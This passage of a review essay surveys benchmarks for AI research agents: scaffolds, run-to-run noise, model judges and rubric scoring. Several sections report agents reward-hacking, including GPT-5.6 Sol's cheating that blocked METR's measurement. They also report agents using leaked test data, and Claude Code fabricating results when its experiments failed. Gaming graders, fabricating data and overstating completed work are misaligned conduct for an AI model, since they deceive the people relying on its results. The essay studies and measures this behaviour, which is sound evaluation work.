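The violations also complicate the function-calling results. The public dataset for that exam has a part labeled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max used it with three of the four base models. The judge should have reduced the scores of those runs to the base score, so the 89% presumably comes from a clean run, though Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can miss cases.

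### Starting from empty weights

PreTrainBench, from early December 2026, tests pretraining, the more expensive stage, and gives an agent 16 H100s, 24 hours and internet access. The reported averages over three runs are 35.6 for Gemini 4 Neon and 34.7 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Some human-made reference models score below these figures and others above.

The 0.9-point lead probably means very little. If *s* is the standard deviation between runs of the same agent, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of

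$$s\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 0.82\,s$$

With so few runs, a lead of 0.9 would be statistically significant by a conventional test only if the standard deviation *s* were about 0.4 or less. It could be that small on PreTrainBench, but on PostTrainBench the standard deviations of the overall scores range from 0.8 to 4.5. With a standard deviation of 1.8, the value for Opus 4.6, two equally good agents would score at least 0.9 points apart more than half the time. It's safer to say that both agents ranked somewhere among the human-made models. How impressive that is depends on which models they beat and how much compute went into those models.

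In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the shortest time, and they publish the code for each record. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues turned the contest into a benchmark by asking agents to reproduce the improvements behind the records. According to Rank and colleagues, the best agents recovered only 46% of the human speed-up, even with hints. Andrej Karpathy later released autoresearch, a small testbed in which an agent edits a training program to get the lowest prediction error in a fixed time.

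Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, build on Karpathy's testbed but replace its single goal with nine. The agent tries to reduce the model's size, one of five training costs (tokens of text, updates, time, computation or memory) or one of three costs of running the finished model. For each objective *j*, it looks for a program *p* that solves

$$\min_p \ \mathrm{Target}_j(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{BPB}(p) < 1.05, \quad \mathrm{Resources}_j(p) < b_j$$

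BPB (bits per byte) is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. The threshold of 1.05 is slightly higher than the starting program's result, so the agent can't shrink the model by making its predictions much worse. The limits *b* keep the agent from reducing its use of one resource by using too much of another. Each search gets 100 experiments on an A100 GPU, with up to 10 minutes of training in each.

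Within those limits, searches using Claude Opus 5 cut the model from 50.3 million parameters to 13.2 million. Separate searches reduced peak training memory from 44 GiB to 0.37 GiB and the time needed to reach the quality threshold from 600 seconds to 210. Chen and colleagues tested several scaffolds with Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The simplest, which keeps a single program and tries one change at a time, came second overall with both models.

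Ten minutes of training is very short, so Chen and colleagues retrained six of the winning programs for an hour. After 30 minutes, one had reached a given quality with 43% less text than the starting program needed. By the end of the hour it had fallen behind, at 0.948 bits per byte to the starting program's 0.930. Its learning rate was scheduled for a short run and had dropped to its minimum after about 27 minutes. Chen and colleagues also gave an agent a library of ideas from all the searches and had it look for the best model at one hour. The model it found reached 0.911 bits per byte, better than the starting program at the same model size. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the ideas and how much from another round of search.

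Gains can also disappear as models grow, and testing for that takes far more computing. The OpenRSI Index, currently a preview, is an attempt at such testing. OpenRSI, a research community, runs the project, and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and Amazon's A-EVO Lab jointly lead it. In one of its three sample tasks, the agent designs an optimizer, the rule for changing a network's parameters during training. The task compares the new rule with an existing one, AdamH, on six model sizes from 550 million to 2.5 billion parameters. The other two tasks involve post-training a 122-billion-parameter model and training an image generator.

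| Benchmark | Budget for one run | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| PostTrainBench | 10 hours on one H100 | 10 |
| Auto-Research Arena | 100 experiments of up to 10 minutes on one A100 | about 17 |
| Singularity-Bench, pretraining task | 12 hours on four GB300s | 48 |
| PreTrainBench | 24 hours on 16 H100s | 384 |
| OpenRSI Index, sample tasks | varies by task | 5,815 to 20,864 |

The chips differ in speed, so the last column is only a rough guide. Rank and colleagues assume that an H100 costs $2.50 to $3 an hour. At that price, the largest OpenRSI task would cost $52,000 to $63,000 per run, compared with about $30 on PostTrainBench. Few groups could afford to repeat it often enough to measure how much results vary between runs.

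### Known recipes and new methods

An agent can score well on any of these tasks without inventing anything. Methods for training language models are widely available online and therefore in the agents' training data, and some of the benchmarks also let the agent look them up. On this view, a high score shows that the agent can apply known methods, which is less than research requires.

In PostTrainBench, agents could use any training method, but all of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only the Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage after fine-tuning, an order that DeepSeek-R1's developers had already published. Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight or more versions of its training script per task. Across the agents, revisions mostly changed the data and settings rather than the method.

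Still, much real development consists of getting known recipes to work. Zhou and colleagues compare agents with human systems that are themselves published recipes, such as the one for the open model OLMo 2, and the researchers adapted some of them to new hardware. Getting a recipe to work on a particular machine before the time runs out takes skill, as the Opus 4.5 run shows. The 46% on the NanoGPT speedrun suggests that knowing what to do was not enough, at least for the agents of 2025. An agent that could do this reliably would save a laboratory a great deal of work, but it would be weaker support for forecasts in which AI systems keep finding better methods than people have.

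Zhou and colleagues cut off internet access in Singularity-Bench, so an agent can't score well by finding a solution online. The benchmark has six tasks, ranging from pretraining to managing a cluster of GPUs. In the pretraining task, the agent gets a basic training program, 8 million web documents and no trained weights, and Zhou and colleagues test its model on 4,007 private documents. In another task, the agent may not use supervised fine-tuning, so it has to build a reinforcement-learning system. Opus 5.5 matched or beat the human-built system on all six tasks. It scored 1.25 on the combined index, while the other ten agents averaged 0.60.

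That is strong evidence that the best agent no longer needs to download a solution, but it may still have memorized one. The human systems are also easier to beat than they sound. For pretraining, Zhou and colleagues ran two published recipes for 12 hours on the agent's hardware and kept the better one, whereas the agent could choose its model's size and design to suit the 12-hour limit. Engineers with the same freedom and deadline would be harder to beat.

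Auto-Research Arena also compared the agents with an automatic tuner called TPE, which has no language model and can only adjust a fixed list of settings. TPE reduced the model to 26.4 million parameters, while the searches with Opus 5 all got below 18 million, so the agents did more than adjust settings. In one search, they replaced the network's eight separate layers with a single layer applied eight times, and gave each pass its own learned strength. Researchers had published a closely related method in 2026. Chen and colleagues say that the agents' version differs in its details, but they don't claim that it is scientifically novel.

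To tell a new method from a remembered one, researchers could replace each unusual part of the agent's program with its nearest published equivalent and retrain the model several times at a larger size. Worse results would mean the agent had contributed something the published methods lack, while unchanged results would mean known methods are enough to explain the score. Using an agent with no web access, whose training data ended before the related work appeared, would also help. Researchers can't yet tell whether the single-layer design was new or remembered, because the related paper and the models behind the agents came out in the same year.

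## How search methods, budgets, noise and cheating change a score

In Auto-Research Arena, a scaffold chose after every experiment which program Opus 5 should change next. The same model could have scored differently with another scaffold, or with 20 experiments instead of 100. A leaderboard that lists only model names therefore leaves out the scaffold and the budget, which both affect every result.

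*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the scaffold can affect scores on CORE-Bench, where an agent gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to run the code and report particular results. The table gives the share of 39 tasks that each combination solved.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 100% | 51.3% |
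| OpenCode | 82.1% | 84.6% |
| The developer's own (Claude Code or Codex CLI) | 92.3% | 94.9% |

Opus 4.6 wins easily in CORE-Agent and GPT-5.4 wins narrowly in the other two. Reasoning settings vary somewhat across the table, but GPT-5.4 solved 17 more tasks in Codex CLI than in CORE-Agent with the same setting. Based on the logs, part of this gap comes from how GPT-5.4 got its answers. In CORE-Agent, it got 56% of them by having a vision model read a figure, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. Across the agents, reading a figure usually worked after a clean run of the paper's code, but only about half the time when an agent had already abandoned that code.

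The budget matters too, though sometimes less than the scaffold. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on optimization problems from programming contests. At $5 per run, a better scaffold raised its score from 1,536 to 1,790. Raising the limit to $20 and tripling the hours added only another 68 points. At $20, Gemini 3 Flash in the better scaffold also beat the far more expensive Claude Fable 5 in the weaker one, by 1,858 to 1,796. On MLE-bench, however, Fable 5 scored about the same in both scaffolds.

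### Greedy, tree and evolutionary search

Most research scaffolds repeatedly pick an earlier program, ask the model to change it, run the new version and record its score. They differ mainly in which programs they pick and which they keep.

Greedy hill-climbing keeps a single program. Suppose the program classifies 80% of pictures correctly. The model's first change raises this to 81%, so the new version replaces the old one. The model then adds a layer to the network and accuracy falls to 79%, so the scaffold discards the layer, even if the larger network would have reached 85% with a lower learning rate. If a change crashes the program, the agent gets a few chances to repair it. The greedy agent in the comparison below comes from Karpathy's autoresearch.

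Tree search keeps the discarded versions as well. The scaffold stores each program as a node, linked to the program it came from, and can return to any of them. AIDE starts with several separate drafts. It usually improves the best working program, but with a set probability it picks a broken one at random and tries to repair it. AIRA, another tree-search agent, gives a bonus to nodes it has rarely tried. The standard form of this rule picks the node *i* with the highest value of

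$$U_i = \bar{x}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}}$$

where x̄ is the average score found through the node, *n* is the number of visits to it, *N* is the number of visits to all the options together, and *c* sets the size of the bonus. Say the 81% program has had 15 visits and the 79% program 2. With *c* = 0.05 their values are 0.832 and 0.850, so the scaffold goes back to the extra layer.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs. OpenEvolve divides its population among several "islands" and sorts each island's programs into a grid of 25 cells, by code length and by how much the code differs from other programs. Each cell keeps only its best program. The scaffold usually picks a parent from a list of the best programs overall, but 20% of the time it picks one at random from the island. The model then changes the parent, and the new program replaces the one in its cell if it scores higher.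 From time to time, neighboring islands exchange their best programs. An odd program with a mediocre score can survive for a long time because it is compared only with similar programs.

### When the simplest search is enough

Agents usually come with their own code editors and other tools, which makes it hard to tell whether a better search method caused a better score. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave six agents the same editor and the same model, GPT-5.4, so that only their search methods differed. The 18 tasks start from public research code and include making a classifier work on unfamiliar pictures and training a network without exposing private data. Each agent had 100 experiments per task and attempted every task three times. The score is the improvement over the baseline as a fraction of the measure's full range, or zero if the result is below the baseline.

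| Agent | Search method | All 18 tasks | 9 "dense" tasks | 9 "sparse" tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveSearch (added later) | greedy, then several branches | 0.208 | 0.345 | 0.071 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | tree, in four stages | 0.193 | 0.318 | 0.067 |
| Autoresearch | greedy | 0.192 | 0.349 | 0.035 |
| AIDE | tree, with random repairs | 0.178 | 0.300 | 0.056 |
| OpenEvolve | evolutionary | 0.151 | 0.239 | 0.062 |
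| The AI Scientist v1 | a list of ideas, tried separately | 0.132 | 0.231 | 0.033 |
| AIRA | tree, with a bonus for rare visits | 0.132 | 0.219 | 0.044 |

Autoresearch, the greedy climber, nearly matched the best tree search, which divides its budget into four stages and keeps a written journal of past experiments. Zou and colleagues attribute this to how often small changes help. On "dense" tasks, many small changes raise the score, so a greedy agent improves quickly. On "sparse" tasks, most changes fail, and an agent that drops every failure gets stuck. Autoresearch came first on the dense tasks and sixth of seven on the sparse ones.

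The explanation is plausible, but Zou and colleagues sorted the tasks after the runs, by the gains these same agents had made. To test it, they built AdaptiveSearch, which searches greedily until progress has almost stopped for 50 experiments and then splits into as many as three branches. AdaptiveSearch scored highest, but on the same 18 tasks that had suggested the idea, and one of its settings uses measurements from the earlier runs on each task. Its lead over The AI Scientist v2 is 0.015. Judging by the spread over the three rounds, The AI Scientist v2's average alone has a standard error of about 0.013, so the order of the top three could easily change in a repeat. The gap of 0.06 between The AI Scientist v2 and AIRA is much more reliable.

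Zou and colleagues also recorded 12 process metrics, covering how the agents explored, how reliably their code ran, how early they improved and what they spent. Agents that beat the baseline sooner tended to get higher final scores (a rank correlation of −0.29 between the step of the first improvement and the final score). The number of tokens used had no relation to the result. Going further from the original code, and in fewer directions, correlated weakly with success over all the tasks, but neither correlation is statistically significant within the dense or the sparse half, so they are weak evidence for how an agent should explore. Removing the agents' own tools may have hurt some designs more than others.

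### Repeated attempts

If an agent succeeds on a task with probability *p*, and its runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* runs is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If an agent solves a task in 20% of attempts (*p* = 0.2), the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts (*k* = 8) succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. A developer could truthfully report either figure. The higher one is useful to someone who can easily tell which attempt worked. A verifier can check eight prediction files, but a person might have to read all eight research papers.

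In *DeltaML-Bench*, Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026) asked agents to beat the reported results of 48 published papers with imperfect public code. They compared Modular, a fairly plain scaffold derived from one of METR's, with their own scaffold, ARG, which searches a tree of solutions and analyzes failures before the next attempt. Each task got 24 hours, split into either four runs of up to 6 hours or two of up to 12. A run counts as gaming if an audit flagged it for cheating.

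| Model and scaffold | Success per run, 4 × 6 h | Success per run, 2 × 12 h | Gaming, 4 × 6 h | Gaming, 2 × 12 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Modular | 9.4% | 15.6% | 10.9% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5, ARG | 33.9% | 49.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Modular | 24.5% | 22.9% | 33.3% | 47.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, ARG | 30.2% | 19.8% | 0% | 0% |

ARG more than tripled GPT-5's success rate in the shorter runs while using slightly fewer tokens, so extra token use doesn't explain the gain. It helped Claude Sonnet 4 much less, and in the longer runs Claude did slightly worse with it.

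Raising the time limit to 12 hours increased GPT-5's success rate per run to 49.0%, but it solved 27 different tasks instead of 30 because it had only two attempts at each. The formula overestimates both counts. If every task had the same 33.9% chance of success per run, four runs would solve 81% of the tasks at least once, but GPT-5 solved 62.5%. Its successes were concentrated on the same easier tasks, and repeated attempts help little on a task that the agent almost never solves. It's unclear why the longer limit helped, since the 12-hour runs lasted only 3.4 hours on average.

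Any improvement over the published number counts as a success, however small. Before accepting a task, workers checked that training would start, but that doesn't show that the code reproduces the paper's result. If the unmodified code sometimes beats the published number by chance, some successes are noise. Large gains were also rare. In each of the eight combinations of model, scaffold and time limit, five tasks accounted for 58% to 98% of the total improvement.

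### Choosing the best of many

Chance distorts a score more when someone reports the best of several results. Suppose an agent writes eight programs that each have a true accuracy of 80%, and chance shifts each measured accuracy independently, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of the eight measurements will on average be about 1.4 standard deviations above the true accuracy, so the best program will appear to score about 81.4%. With 100 programs, the best will appear to score about 82.5%, even though all of them are equally accurate.

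The winner's luck doesn't carry over to fresh data, where its expected score is 80%. For this reason FML-bench, like MLRC-Bench, chooses the winner on validation data and tests it once on separate data. By contrast, each of the four wins over published results on AIRS-Bench was the best of at least 140 runs. Some of the published figures may have benefited from similar luck, but the average run is a better guide to how an agent will usually perform.

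Making many attempts is still legitimate. A company that needs one good forecasting program can reasonably pay for eight runs, as long as it reports the cost of all eight and tests the best program on fresh data.

### Scaffolds that rewrite themselves

A scaffold is a program, so an agent can try to improve it like any other code. Srikanth and colleagues at Weco, which develops AIDE, built AIDE² to do this. An outer agent reads the earlier versions of a research agent and their grades, then rewrites the best one. The new version attempts a fixed set of tasks on a fixed budget. It sees public scores as it works but is graded on private data, and it replaces the previous best only if its grade is higher.

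In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and seven of them became the new best. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's own production agent. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the previous best on the public scores, which shows why the private data was necessary. But choosing the highest of so many private grades introduces the same bias into those grades, so Srikanth and colleagues tested the final version on four benchmarks not used in the selection.

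It improved on the starting version on all four. However, the starting version was a stripped-down AIDE that scored 15.0% on FML-bench, compared with 17.8% for the original AIDE. The final version scored 19.9% there and Weco's production agent scored 19.6%, a difference well within measurement error. Its clearest advantage over the production agent was on the programming-contest problems, where it scored 1,790 to 1,511. Among other changes, the final version used much shorter prompts and switched between approaches more often.

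"Recursive self-improvement" overstates what happened in this run, because the same production agent wrote every rewrite. For improvements to compound, the rewritten agent would have to be better at writing the next rewrite. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by having a version from the middle of the run write the rewrites instead. Over three trials it ended at an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the production agent. They call the result inconclusive, and more trials would be very expensive. So far this is evidence that agents can engineer better scaffolds, but it is still unclear whether such gains would compound.

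### When cheating becomes part of the measurement

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means raising the score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 did this in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of mainly software tasks. On RE-Bench the rate was about 30%, and on one task o3 eventually gamed every run. METR had tested the tasks on people and agents beforehand to make them resistant to cheating.

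METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have put the idea of cheating in its context. The tasks were also harder and the scaffold was different, so the comparison can't isolate one cause. Hiding the scoring function has a drawback, because agents that don't cheat also need information about what to improve.

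By June 2026, cheating had become common enough to prevent METR from measuring one model's 50% time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model, GPT-5.6 Sol, than by any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. R&D World reports three estimates of the model's horizon: 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, its usual rule; over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success; and 71 hours if it left out the cheating runs. The last estimate had a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

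A model's score can depend heavily on how the evaluator treats cheating. Suppose that in ten runs of a task, a model succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if the evaluator drops those runs. Dropping them is fair only if cheating is unrelated to difficulty. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, dropping Sol's cheating runs removed data from some of the most informative tasks. This helps account for the very wide interval.

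METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. The 11.3-hour figure is the most useful for someone who wants finished work, since that person can't use a cheated result. But it may underestimate what Sol could do if it tried every task honestly, which is what an evaluator worried about dangerous abilities needs to know. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, which is a reason to have an evaluator without that condition repeat the test.

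### Answers within the agent's reach

Contamination can inflate a score even when the agent isn't trying to cheat. The answer may be in the model's training data, or the agent may find it in the files or on the web during the test. Nadgir and colleagues found shortcuts and errors in CORE-Bench's original 45 tasks once agents were scoring near the top; weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose them. Twenty tasks allowed shortcuts, and in some the agent could read the answer from a file saved with the code. Another 15 errors included wrong answer keys and tasks that no agent could solve. As a result, the old scores were too high in some places and too low in others.

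After correcting the tasks, Nadgir and colleagues still found scores close to 100%. They also wrote 19 tasks, mostly from other fields such as physics and engineering, and two of the 12 agent setups solved them all. This makes it less likely that the agents were merely fitted to the original subjects, but the models may still have seen some of the papers or code in training. A benchmark can reduce that risk by using only recent papers, as DeltaML-Bench does with work published after January 2024, but each new model's training data may include more of those papers.

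### What the defenses can catch

The easiest defense is to keep the grader and the final test data where the agent can't change or read them. This blocks direct tampering, but not programs that do well only under the exact conditions of the test. To detect those, Srikanth and colleagues asked agents to speed up small GPU programs, then used the results in real training runs. They counted a case as gaming if the program crashed or kept less than half of its apparent speed-up. The rate fell from 55% with the starting version of their agent to 32% with the final one, or from about 21 of 38 cases to 12. Because this check counts any such failure, whatever the cause, it may include honest programs that happen to work badly outside the original test. It also needs a realistic use for each result, which many research tasks lack.

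Audits of the agent's work cover more kinds of cheating. Moukpe and colleagues search the code for results that the agent wrote in by hand, check that a model really trained, and have a language model examine the logs. They found no gaming in 576 scheduled runs with ARG. That is too many runs for the zero to be luck, but they didn't measure how often the audit misses cheating or flags an honest run. The checks look for saved models and training logs, so a scaffold that routinely saves both might draw fewer flags for that reason alone. Moukpe and colleagues warn against treating the result as proof that ARG prevents gaming, and they didn't test which part of the scaffold made the difference.

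## Grading whole papers with rubrics, model judges and peer review

The audits in DeltaML-Bench check whether an agent cheated to get a score that a program computed. When an agent submits a scientific paper, there is often no such score, so someone has to read the paper and judge whether its claims are true and worth making. MLR-Bench uses language models to do this.

Chen and colleagues took the 201 tasks in MLR-Bench from workshops at three large machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML). The agent picks its own question from a workshop's topics and writes an idea of at most 200 words. A search model then collects at least ten related papers, and the agent expands the idea into a proposal. Next, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code writes and runs the experiments on a server with four GPUs. Finally, a model that can read figures turns the results into a paper.

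Chen and colleagues tested models on generating ideas and writing proposals for all 201 tasks, but on running experiments and writing papers for only ten, mostly about trustworthy AI. Claude Code ran the experiments regardless of which model did the other steps, so the comparison is mainly of the models' ideas and writing.

### Two judges, two rankings

MLR-Judge grades work using a set of rubrics and two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model scores the work from 1 to 10, and the final score is their average. They score a finished paper for clarity, novelty, soundness, significance and overall quality. For soundness, they must decide whether the results are real and match the code, which they receive with the paper. The overall score need not be the average of the others, because one serious weakness can lower it. Chen and colleagues treat 6 as the threshold for acceptance.

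| What the judges graded | Models compared | Average overall scores |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | 6 | 7.7 to 8.1 |
| Proposal | 6 | 7.5 to 8.2 |
| Paper written from supplied experimental results | 3 | 5.9 to 6.6 |
| Complete project, from idea to paper | 3 | 3.8 to 4.7 |

The judges rated the complete papers as clear (at least 7.4) and fairly novel (about 7), but poorly supported by evidence (3.4 to 4.1 for soundness). The novelty scores deserve little weight, because a language model's innovation ratings were a poor predictor of performance on MLRC-Bench.

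The high marks for proposals are also little help in choosing between them, because the Claude judge gave an overall score of 8 to all 201 proposals by o4-mini and to every proposal by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The two judges also disagreed about which agent was better. Chen and colleagues compared their own scaffold, MLR-Agent, with AI Scientist-v2, a system that also writes complete papers. Both used o4-mini, except that Claude Code ran MLR-Agent's experiments. These are the average overall scores on the ten tasks:

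| Judge | AI Scientist-v2 | MLR-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.00 | 2.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.50 | 5.70 |
| Average of the two | 4.25 | 3.95 |

The two systems have similar average scores, but each judge strongly preferred a different one. Both gaps are more than three standard errors wide, so chance differences between papers are unlikely to explain them. The Claude judge may have favored experiments that another copy of Claude had run. General leniency doesn't explain its preference, since it gave AI Scientist-v2 a lower score than the Gemini judge did. However, one comparison on ten tasks isn't enough to establish the cause.

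### What agreement with experts proves

To check MLR-Judge against people, Chen and colleagues had two of their ten expert reviewers independently grade each paper with the same rubric as the judge. On all five criteria, the differences between the judge's scores and an expert's were not significantly larger than those between the two experts' scores.

MLR-Bench concludes that MLR-Judge is a reliable substitute for human reviewers, but its test is too easy to support that. The test checks whether the judge's scores differ from the experts' scores by more than the experts' scores differ from each other. Suppose experts give papers a 3, a 5 or a 7 equally often, and two experts agree only by chance. Their scores will differ by 1.8 points on average. A judge that gave every paper a 5 without reading it would differ from the experts by only 1.3 points, so it would pass. A better test would measure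 whether the judge and the experts rank the papers in the same order. The sample is also small, so not finding a significant difference is weak evidence that there is none.

### Papers about experiments that never ran

In eight of the ten tasks, Claude Code reported results based on made-up or placeholder data. In one case that Chen and colleagues traced through the logs, the agent failed to get its experiment to run, so it wrote code that generated plausible results and carried on. Agents fabricated results even when their instructions explicitly forbade it.

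The human reviewers caught some of these cases because the numbers looked wrong. One objected to a score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should have scored about 0.5. But the reviewers mainly read the papers, while MLR-Judge could also inspect the code and logs, and it found more fabrication. It gave an average soundness score of 3.73, compared with 4.42 from the humans. Its advantage here came largely from access to the code and logs, and a human reviewer with time to read them might have found as much.

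Chen and colleagues later had both judges search papers by the two systems for four kinds of error: faked results, methods that the code didn't implement, incorrect citations and mathematical mistakes. Human annotators then checked the evidence for each flag. Faked results and unimplemented methods each appeared in more than half of the ten tasks for both systems, and in almost all of AI Scientist-v2's papers. Incorrect citations appeared in half of MLR-Agent's papers. Since the annotators checked only what a judge had flagged, the true rates could be higher.

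These figures describe models from early 2025. In *YouRA*, Woo, Lee and Huang (2026) repeated the ten tasks with newer Claude models and their own new system, which keeps a permanent file of its hypotheses, failures and evidence. Four newer judge models, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, scored the papers.

| System | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
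| MLR-Agent | 3.10 | 3.62 | 4.42 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 3.62 | 4.28 | 3.88 |
| YouRA | 4.20 | 4.45 | 5.05 |

YouRA came first with every model but stayed below 6. These scores can't be compared with the earlier ones. In the original test, MLR-Agent scored 4.70 with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, higher than any of its scores here, more likely because the new judges are stricter than because the newer models do worse research. The three systems also had different tools and spent different amounts on each paper, so YouRA's lead doesn't come from its design alone, although removing any of its main components lowered its score.

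Woo and colleagues also asked the judges to choose between pairs of papers, and showed each pair in both orders. If a judge's preference changed with the order, they counted the result as a tie. Ties made up 71 of the 240 comparisons, so the order seems to have decided many of the judges' choices.

Three human evaluators then examined 270 of the judges' fabrication and error flags and confirmed 203, or 75%. They confirmed 90% of the flags for unimplemented methods but only 52% of those for nonexistent citations, which a program could check by looking up the papers. Even people found the flags difficult to assess. A fourth evaluator rechecked 90 of them and disagreed on 21, usually by being stricter.

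Two automatic analyses agreed that 27 of YouRA's 30 papers were based on real data, compared with 17 for AI Scientist-v2 and 11 for MLR-Agent. This is better evidence for YouRA than a half-point difference on a ten-point scale, though models also classified the papers. After correction for false alarms, YouRA's papers contained significantly fewer errors than MLR-Agent's, but about as many as AI Scientist-v2's. Woo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet compared their set of judges with human reviewers.

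### How a rubric adds up

A judge that gives a whole paper a 5 leaves it unclear what would have earned a 6. PaperBench's tree of small pass-or-fail criteria avoids this. Imagine that an agent has to replicate a paper and the rubric has two branches, one for the paper's main method (weight 3) and one for an older method used as a comparison (weight 1). The agent's results are:

| Branch | Criterion | Weight within branch | Result |
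|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | The code implements the method | 1 | pass |
| Main method | The training run finishes | 1 | pass |
| Main method | The accuracy matches the paper's | 2 | fail |
| Older method | The code implements the method | 1 | pass |
| Older method | The accuracy matches the paper's | 1 | pass |

The main branch scores (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5, and the other branch scores 1. The whole replication therefore gets

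$$\frac{3 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 1}{3 + 1} = 0.625$$

The agent scores 62.5% without reproducing the paper's main result. This partial credit helps a developer who wants to know how far the agent got, but it could mislead someone who wants to know whether the replication succeeded. The score also depends on the weights. If the two branches had equal weight, the same work would score 75%.

*ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to a complete research project. It grades seven stages of the work, because a research system can write a fluent paper without finishing the experiments behind its conclusions. The main task comes from a published method for decoding movement from recordings of brain activity. The agent gets the research problem, the core idea and the data, and has to establish ten claims, such as that its decoder outperforms every baseline on all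 three subjects. A judge rates 99 items from 0 to 4. Experimental execution counts for half of the score, design and planning for 30%, and analysis and writing for 20%.

GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex, had the highest total of nine systems, 70.6. It scored 77.7 for design and planning, 65.6 for execution and 72.1 for analysis and writing. Every system did worse on execution, where the average was 42.2, than on design, where it was 60.9.

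Jiang and colleagues also had the judge decide whether the evidence met each claim's criterion, a verdict that doesn't enter the score. In its first run, GPT-6 Astra reported success on eight of the ten claims, but the judge accepted only four. So a total of about 70 is compatible with failing most of the claims. Jiang and colleagues scored every run with two judges, which differed considerably in how many of the nine systems' 90 claims they accepted:

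| Judge | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 14 of 90 | 16 of 90 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 of 90 | 9 of 90 |

Both judges support the conclusion that the systems established few of the claims, but neither gives a dependable estimate of how few. The counts are also too small to rank the systems reliably.

To find out where the problems began, Jiang and colleagues started each new stage by giving three of the systems the published paper's results from the earlier stages. The systems' total scores rose by 12 to 21 points, with large gains in execution, so poor plans caused some of the failed experiments. Because the rubric comes from the published paper, an agent might lose points for a different but valid approach. Nearly all of the detailed results come from this one task. On a second paper, the systems met 25 of 88 claims.

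### Requiring every condition

Into the Unknown, by Lee and colleagues, uses a rubric tree like PaperBench's, but a submission passes only if it meets every condition for integrity, completeness and scientific success, so strong work in one branch can't make up for weak work in another. An AI model drafted the task descriptions and rubrics, and the scientists who had proposed the problems made 112 edits. The agents could read all the conditions before they started.

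Nine agents each attempted the 15 problems, and none of the 135 submissions passed. Of these, 114 failed the integrity check, most often because the paper didn't match its code. The judge found this mismatch in 90 submissions, reported numbers that contradicted the evidence in 85, and claims of work the agent hadn't completed in 68.

| Agent's model | Integrity conditions met | Other conditions met | Papers passing the integrity check |
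|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 of 15 |
| The other six | 54.4% to 66.5% | 44.3% to 71.0% | 0 of 15 each |

The zero partly results from the strict rule. If an agent had a 95% chance of meeting each of 30 independent conditions, it would meet all of them only 21% of the time. Missing or inadequate files counted against 128 submissions, and some of those files were records, such as a timestamped plan written before the experiments. The judge recorded missed scientific targets in 83 submissions, so the other 52 failed for different reasons. Strictness makes sense for integrity, because one invented result can ruin a paper, but treating a missing log like a missed scientific goal makes less sense when measuring how much science an agent can do.

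The researchers also checked their judge, GPT-6 Astra, against the scientists. Each scientist read three anonymous AI-written papers on his or her own problem and criticized them. The scientists made 41 criticisms about whether the papers had met the goal, and the judge's verdicts matched all of them. Their broader criticisms were harder to match:

| Subject of the criticism | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed, where covered |
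|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the goal | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| Major weaknesses | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 75% | 64% |

For example, one scientist complained that a paper summarized earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. The judge gave the paper high marks on that point for its comparisons with earlier work.

Since the test consists of criticisms, it mainly shows that the judge finds faults that scientists also find. A judge that failed every paper would also do well. Lee and colleagues have yet to show that the judge would recognize a successful paper, which is difficult while no agent produces one. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine contestants and ranked itself first. The papers the scientists reviewed came from three other models, so the test can't rule out that the judge favored its own work.

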